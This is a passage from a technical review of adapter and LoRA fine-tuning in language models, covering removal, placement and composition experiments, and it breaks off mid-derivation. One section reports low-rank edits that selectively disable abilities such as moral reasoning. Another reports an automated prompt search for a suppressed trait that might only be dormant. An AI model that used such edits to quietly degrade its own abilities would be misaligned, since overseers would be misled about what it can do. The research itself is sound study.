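A mismatch can't explain why the adapters in layers 0 to 4 mattered so little, since it would only have made removing them more harmful. This result counts against the strongest version of the view that adapters redirect the layers after them, because an adapter in layer 0 has the most frozen computation above it to redirect. Perhaps the low adapters had learned to produce only small outputs, which one could check by measuring them.

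### Training without the lower adapters

In *AdapterDrop*, Rücklé, Geigle and colleagues (2020) removed adapters from the lower layers to save computation. If the first few layers have no adapters, a system that runs several tasks on the same text has to compute those layers only once. Removing the adapters from the first five layers made such systems 21% to 42% faster.

The experiments used the smaller RoBERTa, also with 12 layers, and averaged results over eight GLUE tasks. A model trained with adapters in every layer kept 82.2% of its performance after the lowest six were removed, and 43.3% after the lowest 11 were removed. Training without the lower adapters from the start worked far better. This "specialized" version kept 97.1% with five layers dropped. A "robust" version, trained with a random number of layers missing in each batch, kept 95.4% with five dropped, and the same weights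 could run with any number missing.

How much a lower adapter contributes depends on how the upper adapters were trained, not just on its position. Upper adapters trained on their own can perform nearly as well as a full set, but they partly depend on the lower adapters if they were all trained together.

The effect of removing an adapter also seems to depend on how many others are gone. In the model trained with all its adapters, going from seven layers without adapters to eight lowered retained performance by 10 points, whereas removing the adapters from any single layer of BERT lowered performance by at most 2%. The models and tasks differ, so this comparison is loose. The loss also varied around the average from task to task and was largest on CoLA.

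Rücklé and colleagues also trained a single adapter and used it in all 12 layers. It scored 83.0 on average, compared with 85.35 for 12 separate adapters, and had 74,000 parameters instead of 884,000. This result fits the idea that the adapters are redundant better than the idea that each layer's adapter performs its own step. However, the shared adapter receives a different vector at each layer, so its corrections can still differ between layers.

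### Removing the upper adapters from generative models

In models that write text, the upper adapters can be the dispensable ones. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All LoRA Parameters Are Essential*, trained LoRA in every layer of three language models. They then used validation examples to choose a boundary layer, and removed LoRA from all layers above it without retraining. These are their test results for Llama 3.1 8B:

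| Task | LoRA in all layers | Upper LoRA removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 73.1 | 74.3 |
| HotpotQA (questions over several documents), exact match | 73.1 | 74.1 |
| English to Chinese translation, BLEU | 33.0 | 35.8 |
| Dialogue summaries, ROUGE | 38.2 | 38.1 |

The best boundaries lay between layers 15 and 20, so LoRA could be removed from 12 or more of the 32 layers. Differences of about a point may be noise, and the small size of the losses matters more. One exception was the much weaker Phi-2, whose translation score fell from 6.4 to 5.4 after removal.

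Chen and colleagues suggest that the lower LoRA modules help a model extract information from its input, while the upper ones mostly fit the answer to the format of the training data. Removing the upper modules from Llama 2 lowered its F1 score on HotpotQA from 73.5 to 71.6, a drop they attribute to extra words around the correct answer. The removed modules therefore affected the output but contributed little to scores on these tasks.

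BERT needs its upper adapters, while Llama needs its lower ones. One likely reason is that BERT's top vector goes to a new classifier, and its upper layers were not pretrained to produce vectors for it. Llama still produces words through its original output matrix, which its upper layers were pretrained to produce vectors for. If so, the Llama results support the redirection view, because a change in the lower half improves the answer after passing through a dozen or more unmodified layers. The results are equally consistent with reusable modules in those upper layers.

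One can also choose layers by their measured importance, regardless of depth. *LoRA-drop* (2024) found that keeping LoRA in more than about half of the layers brought no significant improvement. The less important layers still contributed something, since removing their LoRA modules altogether lowered the average score by 0.7 points compared with letting those layers share a single module.

### How far the internal vectors move

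Comparing a model's internal vectors before and after training is another way to check whether the original computation is still in place. He, Liu and colleagues (2021) did this in *On the Effectiveness of Adapter-based Tuning for Pretrained Language Model Adaptation*, using the smaller BERT on several GLUE tasks. They passed the same 5,000 tokens through the original model, a model with adapters and a fully fine-tuned model. At every layer of each model, they computed the cosine similarity between the vectors for each pair of tokens, about 12.5 million pairs. They then correlated each trained model's similarities with the original's.

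Adapter tuning and full fine-tuning both changed the vectors mostly in the top layers, but adapter tuning changed them less at each layer. Ruidan He and colleagues conclude that adapters reduce forgetting, partly because each adapter has a skip connection that passes its input through.

Jukić and Šnajder (2023), in *Parameter-Efficient Language Model Tuning with Active Learning in Low-Resource Settings*, found a less uniform pattern. They trained BERT on at most 1,000 labelled examples and compared its vectors for whole texts with the original model's, using a different similarity measure. Up to the eighth layer, the vectors stayed much closer to the original with adapters than with full fine-tuning. In the last four layers there was almost no difference, and in the second-to-last layer the fully fine-tuned model was slightly closer. Adapters may therefore preserve the lower layers' vectors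 but change the upper ones about as much as full fine-tuning does.

Similar geometry doesn't prove that the computation is unchanged. Suppose a layer represents two tokens as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and an adapter rotates both vectors by 90 degrees, to $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The angle between them stays the same, so an analysis of pairwise similarities shows no change. But a frozen unit that reads the first coordinate now receives 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0.

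Small movements can also matter. If a vector of length 10 moves by 0.5 at a right angle to itself, its cosine similarity with the original is still above 0.998, but a frozen unit with a threshold at 0.4 along that direction would switch on. We need to know whether the frozen sublayers still produce the same outputs, and the similarity of pairs of tokens measures this only indirectly.

### Removing one ability with a low-rank edit

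If a model's abilities are separable, it should be possible to damage one and leave the rest alone. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, used LoRA to attempt this. Their training lowers the probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones until the model can't tell them apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \log p(\text{correct}) - \log p(\text{incorrect})$$

Further penalties keep the weights small and sparse and LoRA's output close to zero on general text. The edits have rank 2 and apply to attention and feed-forward matrices. Fu and colleagues measured how much the edit damaged the target ability, along with the model's perplexity on ordinary text (its average uncertainty about the next token) and its average score on 24 kinds of task. Before the edit, Llama 3.2 1B had a perplexity of 11.1 and an average score of 0.50. The third ability in the table is identifying who receives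 something in a sentence.

| Target ability | Fall in accuracy | Perplexity after | Average score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 0.20 | 11.2 | 0.49 |
| Common sense | 0.21 | 11.2 | 0.47 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.43 | 11.2 | 0.49 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.28 | 11.1 | 0.50 |
| Analogical reasoning | 0.20 | 11.1 | 0.48 |

Little else changed on these measures. By contrast, adding noise to the components that causal tracing identified as most important for indirect object identification reduced accuracy by 0.38, but also raised perplexity to 104 and lowered the average score to 0.04. Many tasks evidently rely on those components. The comparison is uneven, though, because training optimised the low-rank edit to preserve the model's behaviour on general text, and the noise had no similar constraint.

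The word "removal" may overstate these results. Guessing between two answers gives an accuracy of 0.5, so a model that falls from 0.9 to 0.7, for example, still has much of the ability. Each test set has only 20 to 40 examples, so a fall of 0.20 means four to eight more wrong answers. An average over 24 tasks can also hide damage to one task, since a fall of 0.24 on that task lowers the average by only 0.01.

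The results also vary with rank, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each ability occupies a subspace of a definite size. For common sense, the rank-2 edit lowered accuracy by 0.21, but edits of rank 1, 4 and 8 lowered it by only 0.03. A rank-8 edit can do anything a rank-2 edit can, so either the training missed a better solution or the measurements are noisy. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a two-dimensional subspace that disables an ability is "not necessarily the unique or minimal causal representation" of it.

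Even removing an ability without harming others wouldn't show that it had occupied a separate part of the model. The edit could detect prompts that look like the target task and spoil the answer at the end, leaving the earlier computation intact. The experiment does show that very small changes can selectively damage a model's behaviour, but this is stronger evidence of how well an edit can be targeted than of how the model is organised.

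### Adapters trained to be discarded

Most removal experiments take out adapters that were meant to stay in the model. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) planned the removal from the start. They wanted a model to learn one trait from its training data without learning another that appears in the same examples. They first trained a LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait alone, then froze it, attached it to the model, and trained a second adapter on the mixed data. After training, they discarded the first adapter and kept the second. Because the first adapter already supplied the unwanted trait, training pushed the second less towards learning it.

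In the clearest case, Riché and colleagues trained one adapter for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to use a cipher that shifts letters by a fixed rule. With that adapter in place, they trained a second on French answers written in the cipher, so no French word appeared in plain form. After they removed the first adapter, the model answered in French but did not reliably use the cipher. The second adapter had learned French separately enough from the cipher to work without the first.

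Across nine setups, the division was generally less clean. Removing the first adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait, but it preserved less of the wanted trait than two competing methods did. One of these names the unwanted trait in the training prompt, and the other adds a fixed steering vector during training. A version with learned gates on the first adapter kept more of the wanted trait but also more of the unwanted one. The answers were about as coherent as those of a model trained on clean data. All the averages have wide confidence intervals, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

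The control experiments by Riché and colleagues bear most directly on separability. When the attached adapter had random weights of the same overall size, the model showed both traits in the training data about as strongly after its removal as after ordinary training. When the attached adapter carried an unrelated trait, such as writing in capitals, removing it weakened both traits. The researchers suggest that the task adapter had learned to express its traits partly in dependence on the other adapter.

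The unwanted trait could likewise be dormant rather than absent. Riché and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would bring it back. In three setups, they found none that worked on models trained with the basic version of the method, except prompts that also worked on the untrained model. They consider this search weak evidence.

### Measuring the interactions directly

Removing one adapter at a time can't test separability. A direct test would be to remove each adapter on its own and each pair together, leaving all the others in place, and then compute each pair's interaction as in the first section.

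The smaller BERT has 24 adapters and therefore 276 pairs, so this takes 301 evaluations and no adapter training. Houlsby and colleagues removed adapters from continuous spans of layers, so they tested only the 11 adjacent pairs out of 66 possible pairs of layers, and small effects may not change their accuracy scores. The correct answer's lead in the logits is a better measure. Taking the absolute value of each interaction before averaging over inputs would also keep positive and negative interactions from cancelling.

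If the interactions are small compared with the effects of single adapters, the adapters contribute separately, at least in pairs. Removing random halves of the adapters would test whether the single and pairwise effects also predict the result for larger groups. Adding adapters to the pretrained model one and two at a time would also help, because an interaction can depend on which other adapters are present. In BERT, retraining the classifier after each removal would show how much of the damage comes from the classifier. Generative models avoid this problem if they keep their original output matrix.

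None of these measurements would show whether the frozen layers still do their original work. Testing that would require ablating each frozen sublayer twice, once with the adapters on and once with them off, and comparing the effects. If ablating a sublayer has an equally large effect in both cases for the same input, the adapters probably haven't changed its role. If a sublayer hardly matters in the pretrained model but becomes essential once the adapters are on, they have given it a new role.

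## What the best position for an adapter says about attention and feed-forward sublayers

The best position for an adapter differs between tasks even when the frozen sublayers are the same, so it can't depend on the neighbouring sublayer alone. At least three other things can make a position good. The vector the adapter reads there may contain the information the task needs. The same number of trained parameters may improve performance more there, for example because the adapter can write in more directions. Later frozen layers may also be able to use a change made there.

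### Prefix tuning as a gated parallel adapter

A fair comparison of positions has to hold everything else about the adapters constant. The general scheme of Junxian He and colleagues makes this possible. It specifies how a method computes its correction $\Delta h$, which vector it takes as input, which vector it modifies, and how it combines the correction with the original vector. The correction can be added directly, multiplied by a constant and then added, or combined through a gate.

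Their least obvious result is that prefix tuning fits this scheme. Prefix tuning, a method from 2021, trains $l$ additional keys $P_k$ and $l$ additional values $P_v$ for every attention head, and each token can attend to them as if they came from $l$ extra tokens at the start of the text. Take one head and one token $x$. Let $s_i$ be the token's scores against the prefix keys and $t_j$ its scores against the keys of the real tokens. The softmax covers both sets of scores, so the head's output is

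$$\frac{\sum_i e^{s_i}p_i + \sum_j e^{t_j}v_j}{\sum_i e^{s_i} + \sum_j e^{t_j}}$$

where $p_i$ are the prefix values and $v_j$ the values of the real tokens. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the total weight that goes to the prefix:

$$\lambda(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i}}{\sum_i e^{s_i} + \sum_j e^{t_j}}$$

The output is then a mixture of two ordinary attention averages. Writing $h$ for the head's original output,

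$$h \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,h + \lambda\,\text{softmax}(xW_qP_k^\top)P_v$$

If we rename $W_qP_k^\top$ as $W_{\text{down}}$ and $P_v$ as $W_{\text{up}}$, and let $f$ be the softmax, the second term becomes $\lambda f(xW_{\text{down}})W_{\text{up}}$. This is a parallel adapter with bottleneck dimension $l$ and gate $\lambda$.

The formula also shows that a prefix can't change the relative weights a head gives to the real tokens. Suppose a head gives two real tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and a prefix takes half of the total weight. The new weights are 0.3 and 0.2, so their ratio is the same. A prefix therefore can't correct a head that attends to the wrong token, and neither can a parallel adapter. Comparisons of position group both with LoRA on the queries or keys as changes to attention, although LoRA there can change which tokens a head attends to.

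### Attention against feed-forward sublayers

He and colleagues compared positions on two tasks, summarising news articles (XSum) and translating English into Romanian. They used BART and its multilingual version, which have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. These models contain three attention sublayers for every two feed-forward ones, so adapters of the same size add up to more parameters at attention. ROUGE-2 measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary, and BLEU similarly compares a translation with a reference. All the modules in this table have a bottleneck of 200:

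| Module | Parameters trained | XSum, ROUGE-2 | Translation, BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential adapter at attention | 3.6% | 19.30 | 35.3 |
| Parallel adapter at attention | 3.6% | 20.31 | 35.6 |
| Prefix tuning | 3.6% | 20.46 | 35.6 |
| Sequential adapter at feed-forward | 2.4% | 19.98 | 35.6 |
| Parallel adapter at feed-forward | 2.4% | 20.66 | 36.4 |

Parallel adapters did better than sequential ones at both sublayers. At the feed-forward sublayer, they led by 0.68 points on XSum. (The paper's text gives 1.7, which doesn't match its table.) At the attention sublayer, they led by 1.0, even though a parallel adapter there doesn't receive the information that attention has just gathered from other tokens. Access to that information evidently wasn't what limited these adapters' performance.

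Adapting the feed-forward sublayers generally works better than adapting the attention sublayers, often with fewer parameters. LoRA scored 21.31 on XSum when applied to the feed-forward sublayers and 20.29 when applied to attention. For parallel adapters with a bottleneck of 512, the difference was 0.15 points on XSum and 0.9 on translation. Multiplying the feed-forward adapter's output by 4 raised its XSum score by 0.56, so for these adapters, scaling the output mattered more on this task than the choice of sublayer.

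Very small modules worked better at attention than at the feed-forward sublayer. At a bottleneck of 30, which He and colleagues describe as 0.1% of the parameters, a parallel adapter scored 33.7 BLEU at attention and 33.0 at the feed-forward sublayer. Prefix tuning reached 35.2, and a parallel adapter split across the attention heads reached 35.3. The 0.1% looks too low, because scaling down their figures for a bottleneck of 200 gives about 0.5% at attention and 0.4% at the feed-forward sublayer. The attention adapter therefore also had about 50% more parameters.

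Most of the advantage at this size comes from the split into heads. In a model with 16 heads and vectors of 1,024 numbers, each head outputs 64 numbers. An ordinary adapter with a bottleneck of 30 can write in 30 of the 1,024 directions. A prefix of length 30 has the same number of parameters but can write in 30 of the 64 directions in every head, or 480 in total. The comparison lacks a feed-forward adapter that splits its output into 16 parts in the same way, so the result shows that writing in more directions helps, but not that attention is the better place to do so.

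He and colleagues hypothesize that feed-forward sublayers learn textual patterns specific to a task, whereas attention learns relations between pairs of positions, which need little extra capacity for a new task. None of their experiments tests this. A task that requires new relations between positions but no new textual patterns would test it, since modifying attention should then work better than modifying the feed-forward sublayers, even with large modules. In practice, they combined short prefixes at attention with large, scaled parallel adapters at the feed-forward sublayers. This combination trained 6.7% of the parameters and scored 21.90 on XSum, against 21.94 for full fine-tuning.

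Later comparisons found different best positions. *PLoP* (2025), which proposes a way to choose which types of matrix to adapt, cites some earlier studies that favour attention, others that favour feed-forward sublayers, and others in which the best choice varied with the model and task.

*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, reports a better-controlled comparison using LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B. The attention-only version had twice the rank of the feed-forward version, so that both trained about the same number of parameters (0.25 and 0.24 billion), and each version had its own tuned learning rate. Attention-only LoRA still did clearly worse, and adding it to feed-forward LoRA brought no benefit. The ranking was the same in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, on a small set of reasoning examples, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics.

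Thinking Machines suggest an explanation that assumes nothing about what feed-forward sublayers compute. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $i$ with respect to all the weights. A small training step on token $j$ changes the log-probability of token $i$ by an amount proportional to

$$g_i \cdot g_j = \sum_l g_i^{(l)} \cdot g_j^{(l)}$$

where $l$ runs over the model's weight matrices. Matrices with more weights contribute more terms to this sum, and in Llama 3.1 8B the feed-forward matrices hold about four times as many weights as the attention matrices. LoRA at the feed-forward sublayers therefore preserves most of the sum and learns much as full fine-tuning would. If this is right, the better position only shows where most of the weights are.

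### A component can be important and still be a bad place for LoRA

Hybrid models allow a more direct check, because they combine attention with a recurrent component, which updates a running summary of the text as it reads. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Where Should LoRA Go?*, studied two small ones. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, 18 layers are recurrent and 6 use attention, while every layer of Falcon-H1-0.5B has both components side by side. Earlier work by the same researchers had found that removing attention from such models multiplied their perplexity by about 82, and that removing the recurrent component multiplied it by more than 35,000. They then trained rank-16 LoRA on 2,000 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, at different components each time, and measured accuracy on the same benchmark:

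| LoRA placed at | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Falcon-H1-0.5B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (untrained) | 29.7 | 38.3 |
| Attention | 39.8 | 55.5 |
| Feed-forward | 38.3 | 50.8 |
| Recurrent component | 14.8 | 46.9 |
| Attention and feed-forward | 14.8 | 49.2 |
| All components | 37.5 | 50.4 |

Removing attention did far less damage than removing the recurrent component, yet attention was the best place for LoRA in both models. The best position for an adapter is therefore not necessarily the component the model depends on most. Borobia and colleagues suggest that the recurrent weights are too tightly tuned to tolerate changes, while attention is more flexible. They trained each version only once and tested it on at most 256 problems, so attention's lead over the feed-forward sublayers in Qwen was at most four problems.

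Qwen's collapse with LoRA at both attention and the feed-forward sublayers is harder to explain. By the measure from the first section, the interaction is −33.6 points, but the two sets of adapters were trained together, so the figure reflects how training went as well as how the adapters affect each other. The same combination also gave poor GSM8K scores after training on code and on general conversation. Borobia and colleagues propose that the two sets change the model in incompatible ways when the recurrent layers can't adjust, but this wouldn't explain why the 4-billion-parameter version had no such problem. *Auto-Features* (2026) tested recognition of car features in text, and LoRA at attention and the feed-forward sublayers scored 64.49%, compared with 64.54% for LoRA everywhere. The collapse may be specific to the smaller model, to the mathematical benchmark or to the training settings.

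### One adapter at a time

In *Towards Optimal Adapter Placement for Efficient Transfer Learning*, Nowak, Mercea and colleagues trained one adapter per run, because the effect of a single position can't be isolated in a model with dozens of adapters. This allowed them to find that the best layer depends on the task. They averaged three runs for each position and tested both the smaller RoBERTa and the image transformer (ViT-B/16) from the first section.

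Within a layer, placing the adapter beside attention or beside the feed-forward sublayer usually made little difference. The two exceptions were in the later layers of the image model, where the feed-forward position was better for counting objects and the attention position was better for locating a shape. Nowak and colleagues conclude that the choice of layer matters more than the choice of sublayer, which leaves little difference between attention and feed-forward sublayers for a theory of their roles to explain.

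They then let an adapter read from one point in the network and write to another. The 12 layers have 25 such points, counting the input, and they tested 81 of the 625 possible pairs. A recurrent adapter reads from a late point and writes to an earlier one, so the model must run twice on the same input. The first pass computes the late vector, and the second adds the adapter's output at the earlier point and continues from there.

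The best recurrent adapter beat the best parallel one on five of seven tasks. On iNaturalist, a species-recognition task, the recurrent adapter scored 74.2% and the parallel one 73.4%. Most of the other differences were within the variation between runs. The comparison also favours recurrent adapters because the best placement was chosen by test accuracy, from 36 recurrent placements but only 24 parallel ones. The number of placements can't be the whole explanation, though, because 36 placements that skipped forward never beat the parallel adapters. On iNaturalist and on Places365, a scene-recognition task, adapters that read the last layer's output and wrote after the third layer did very well. Such an adapter can use information that the model computes late, and nine frozen layers can then process the change it makes.

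Nowak and colleagues also looked for a way to predict good positions before training. For a linear adapter that reads a vector $x_i$ and writes at point $j$, the gradient for one example is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{i,j}} = x_i^\top\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}$$

For a single vector, this matrix has rank 1. They averaged it over a batch and counted how many singular values were needed to reach 99% of the total. If all the examples needed a correction in the same direction, the average would still have rank 1, so a high count means that different examples need different corrections. Across positions on iNaturalist, the count had a rank correlation of 0.82 with test accuracy, while the overall size of the gradient had a correlation of only 0.42. The count was a much weaker predictor on some of the small datasets. It also can't show why a position is good, because the formula multiplies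 the adapter's input, $x_i$, by the effect that a change in $x_j$ has on the loss through the layers above, $\partial L/\partial x_j$.

To compare positions for a LoRA adapter, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, calculated how large the adapter's first gradient would be at each matrix of two 8-billion-parameter models. In each model, one matrix stood out, the last in a feed-forward sublayer (layer 6 of Qwen3-8B and layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct). In Qwen, this matrix, one of 252, accounted for 15% to 18% of the total on one dataset.

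Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient peaked at the same matrix on all four training datasets. This does not necessarily contradict Nowak and colleagues' finding that the best position depends on the task, because they compared accuracy after training at every position rather than gradients. The peak arises from a few unusually large numbers in the matrix's input, combined with a large error signal in the early layers. It existed before any fine-tuning, so it may have little to do with what a particular task requires.

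After general instruction training in Llama, a single adapter at the best position scored 61.8 on average, while LoRA in all layers scored 58.2. The model had scored 61.0 before training, so most of the single adapter's lead came from LoRA lowering the score. On HumanEval, a coding test, both methods raised the score from 56.7 to 65.9.

Another comparison by Zhang and colleagues did not show the feed-forward advantage that Thinking Machines found. LoRA scored 60.2 when applied to every attention matrix and 60.1 when applied to every feed-forward matrix. Both results could be correct, because many of the benchmarks in Zhang's comparison test abilities the model already had, while Thinking Machines mostly measured how well a model learned its training data. The best position for learning something new may differ from the best position for preserving what a model already knows.

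### Which sublayers carry LoRA's effect

LoRA can be in one sublayer and have most of its effect through another. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, trained rank-8 LoRA on the query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, leaving the feed-forward sublayers without any adapters. They did this with four datasets, covering general instructions in Chinese and in English, programming, and dialogue. They then intervened on the output of one sublayer $c$ at a time and measured the change in the probability of the model's top token $t^*$:

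$$S_c(x) = \left|\,p_{\text{LoRA}}(t^*\mid x) - p_{\text{ablate}(c)}(t^*\mid x)\,\right|$$

The feed-forward sublayers accounted for 58.4% of the total change and attention for 41.6%. This is weak evidence that LoRA works mainly through the feed-forward sublayers, because ablating a sublayer also removes what it did before LoRA. In Qwen without LoRA, the feed-forward share was already 56% to 60% on the three datasets for which Zuo and colleagues give a figure, so the 58.4% mostly reflects the original model.

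Zuo and colleagues ran a better-designed experiment that isolates what LoRA changed. They recorded each sublayer's output with LoRA switched off, then ran the model with LoRA on and replaced only one sublayer's output with the recording. Any effect of the replacement comes from the difference LoRA had made to that output.

| Dataset | Feed-forward share of LoRA's effect | Feed-forward share without LoRA |
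| --- | --- | --- |
| English instructions | 62.4% | 58.1% |
| Programming | 63.8% | 60.0% |
| Dialogue | 62.5% | 56.2% |

The feed-forward weights are the same in both runs, so these sublayers contribute to LoRA's effect only because attention now gives them different input. This is some of the clearest evidence that adapters change what the frozen layers after them compute. It also shows that an adapter's position is a poor guide to where its effect arises. The exact shares are less reliable because the effects overlap. Replacing an attention output also changes the input of every feed-forward sublayer above it, so part of the effect attributed to attention passes through feed-forward sublayers.

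Within attention, Zuo and colleagues removed LoRA from one type of matrix at a time. The value matrices, which determine what attention copies between tokens, accounted for about 46% of the effect. The query and key matrices, which determine where it copies from, accounted for about 27% each, or about 54% together.

The most important layers varied between tasks. For each of four datasets, Zuo and colleagues listed the seven most important of the 24 layers. The first three layers were on all four lists. The lists for Chinese and English instructions had six layers in common, but every other pair shared only the first three and at most one other layer. Two random lists would share about two layers.

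They also tested whether importance in the frozen model can guide adapter placement. In a 36-layer model, they ablated each sublayer before training and put LoRA only in the layers with the largest effects. Adapting 12 layers chosen this way gave a perplexity of 12.3 on Chinese instructions, compared with 14.1 for the first 12 layers and 16.4 for a random choice. With four layers, choosing the first four did equally well, and with 28, choosing the first 28 did better. Ablation therefore gives some guidance about which layers to adapt in this model, but in the hybrid Qwen model, LoRA did the most harm in the component that ablation had identified as important.

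### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

Ordinary parallel and sequential adapters can't separate the information at a position from the usefulness of a change there, because they read and write at almost the same place. Suppose a single adapter with a fixed number of parameters gets these scores, depending on where it reads and writes:

| | Writes early | Writes late |
| --- | --- | --- |
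| Reads early | 60 | 50 |
| Reads late | 80 | 70 |

Reading from a late layer adds 20 points because the information is available there, and writing to an early layer adds 10 because more frozen layers can then use the change. A researcher who tries only parallel adapters gets 60 points with an early adapter and 70 with a late one, and wrongly concludes that late layers are the best place to intervene, when they are better only for reading and are worse for writing.

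The grid of reading and writing points that Nowak and colleagues tested suits this experiment. But they chose learning rates for a model with all 24 adapters and reused them for models with only one, which may have favoured some positions. A full version would tune the learning rate and scale separately for each pair of points, run two passes for every pair to equalise computation, and repeat everything with several bottleneck sizes. If the ranking of positions changes or disappears as the bottleneck grows, the original ranking mainly reflected how much an adapter could do at each position with few parameters.

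If the score depends mostly on the reading point, the likely explanation is that some points hold more information useful for the task. One could check this by training a small classifier on the frozen model's vectors at each point, since its accuracy should rise and fall with the adapter's. If the score depends mostly on the writing point, the difference probably comes from how the later layers respond to the adapter's output. To check that, one could record the outputs of all the frozen sublayers above the writing point with the adapter off, and insert them into the run with the adapter on. The adapter's vector then reaches the end of the model only through the skip connections, so any improvement that disappears must have depended on the later sublayers responding to the change.

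To test whether the best position owes its advantage to the sublayer beside it, one could replace that sublayer's output with its average over many inputs, then retrain a single adapter at each position, one at a time. If the same position is still the best, its advantage probably doesn't come from what the sublayer computes. The adapter would need a very small bottleneck, because a larger one could learn to replace the missing computation.

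## Whether separately trained adapters can be combined

Composability, the most demanding of the three claims, requires separately trained adapters to work together without further training. In the toy model of the first section, two adapters that each worked perfectly alone failed as a pair. Real adapters have met this requirement in at least one arrangement, which transfers a task from one language to another.

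### Swapping the language under a task adapter

In *MAD-X*, Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020) started with XLM-R, a text model with 270 million parameters, pretrained on 100 languages. They wanted it to perform tasks in languages with no labelled examples, including some absent from its pretraining data. They first trained an adapter for each language to predict hidden words in Wikipedia text in that language. They then trained a task adapter on top of one frozen language adapter, such as the English one, and replaced that language adapter with the one for another language, such as Quechua.

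An additional "invertible" adapter, which adjusts the token vectors before the first layer, is swapped along with the language adapter. The task adapter and the Quechua adapters are never trained together, so using them together tests whether separately trained adapters can be combined.

The main experiment was named entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Pfeiffer and colleagues used 16 languages and tested every pairing of a source language, which supplied the labelled examples, with a target language. These are the average F1 scores:

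| Version | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Whole model trained on the task | 32.6 |
| Whole model trained on target-language text, then on the task | 35.2 |
| Task adapter only | 29.8 |
| Task and language adapters | 37.6 |
| Task, language and invertible adapters | 38.2 |

The language-specific adapters add about 8 points to the task adapter's score alone. The improvement over the fully trained model is uneven. With Arabic as the source language, the score rose from 36.4 to 58.2, which accounts for almost a quarter of the total gain. With Burmese, Mingrelian or Guaraní as the source, it fell slightly. The averages also include the 16 cases where the source and target languages are the same, so no adapter needs swapping. With multilingual BERT as the base model, the method gained only 1.5 points, and on question answering in widely spoken languages it did about as well as XLM-R. Pfeiffer and colleagues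 reused the same language adapters for question answering and a commonsense reasoning test, so these adapters don't depend on a single task.

The two adapters are composable without being separable. Let $r$ be the output of the feed-forward sublayer and $h$ its normalised version. Leaving out the biases, the language adapter computes $\ell$ and the task adapter computes $t$:

$$\ell = r + f(hD_1)U_1 \qquad\qquad t = r + f(\ell D_2)U_2$$

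The task adapter takes $\ell$ as input but adds its correction to $r$, so the language adapter affects later layers only through the task adapter's bottleneck, which has 48 dimensions, compared with 384 in the language adapter. The pair works because the task adapter has learned to use the output of a language adapter in this position, and the Quechua adapter, trained the same way between the same frozen layers, apparently produces output in a similar form.

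The frozen layers probably help keep that form stable. *AdapterFusion* mentions later work that considerably improved transfer between languages by leaving out the adapters in the last layer. The paper suggests that adapters there may be less comparable because no frozen layer follows them.

*Cross-Lingual Transfer with Target Language-Ready Task Adapters* (2023) describes a successor to the method, BAD-X, which does not swap language adapters. BAD-X trains each language adapter on both the source and the target language, and the task adapter always runs with the language adapter it was trained with. However, covering every pair of 16 languages this way takes 120 language adapters instead of 16.

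### Combining adapters with a trained layer

Adapters for different tasks have no natural order in which to stack them. *AdapterFusion* runs them side by side and trains a new attention layer to combine their outputs. At each token, the feed-forward output $h$ provides the query, and the output $z_n$ of each adapter provides a key and a value:

$$o = \sum_n \text{softmax}_n\big((hQ)\cdot(z_nK)\big)\,z_nV$$

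Training on the target task's labelled data updates the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, while BERT and the adapters for all 16 tasks stay frozen. Mean accuracy with fusion was 77.3, compared with 76.1 for each task's own adapter and 75.5 for full fine-tuning. Ten of the 16 tasks improved by more than 0.3 points, but three small datasets account for over four-fifths of the average gain. RTE, for example, rose from 71.0 to 76.8. On these small tasks, the fusion layer often gave high weights to adapters from large tasks such as MNLI, so it seems to extract useful information from other tasks' adapters.

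In the smaller BERT, the fusion layer has about 21 million parameters, roughly a fifth as many as the model and 24 times as many as one adapter. According to *I2I* (2023), fusion adds 20% to 40% of the pretrained model's parameter count for each task, and in one vision-language model the fusion layers would have more parameters than the model itself after five tasks. Since the fusion layer has to learn from the target task, the result is evidence that adapters contain reusable information, but not that they can be combined without further training.

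### Why two stored facts don't make an inference

To answer some questions, a model must use a fact from one adapter to look up a fact in another. Suppose a company trains one adapter on its database of marriages and another on its database of addresses. The first learns that Anna is married to Ben, and the second that Ben lives in Rome. Without the adapters, the model gives Anna's spouse as Carl, Carl's home as Paris and Ben's as Oslo, so when asked where Anna's spouse lives, it answers Paris. With both adapters on, it should answer Rome.

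Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove that adding the two adapters together fails in a simplified transformer. It has one layer, with a single attention head and a very wide feed-forward sublayer. All its weights are random and fixed except the last matrix $W$, which turns the hidden units into a score for every possible answer. Let $\phi_1$ be the hidden units for the prompt "Anna, spouse" and $\phi_2$ those for "Ben, home". The smallest change to $W$ that corrects each fact has rank 1:

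$$\Delta W_1 = \frac{(e_{\text{Ben}} - e_{\text{Carl}})\,\phi_1^\top}{|\phi_1|^2} \qquad\qquad \Delta W_2 = \frac{(e_{\text{Rome}} - e_{\text{Oslo}})\,\phi_2^\top}{|\phi_2|^2}$$

Here $e_{\text{Ben}}$ is a vector with a 1 for Ben and 0 for every other answer. Multiplying $\Delta W_1$ by $\phi_1$ gives exactly $e_{\text{Ben}} - e_{\text{Carl}}$, the required correction.

The two-step prompt "Anna, spouse, home" produces a third pattern of hidden units, $\phi_{12}$, which partly overlaps with both of the others. The summed adapters therefore change the scores by

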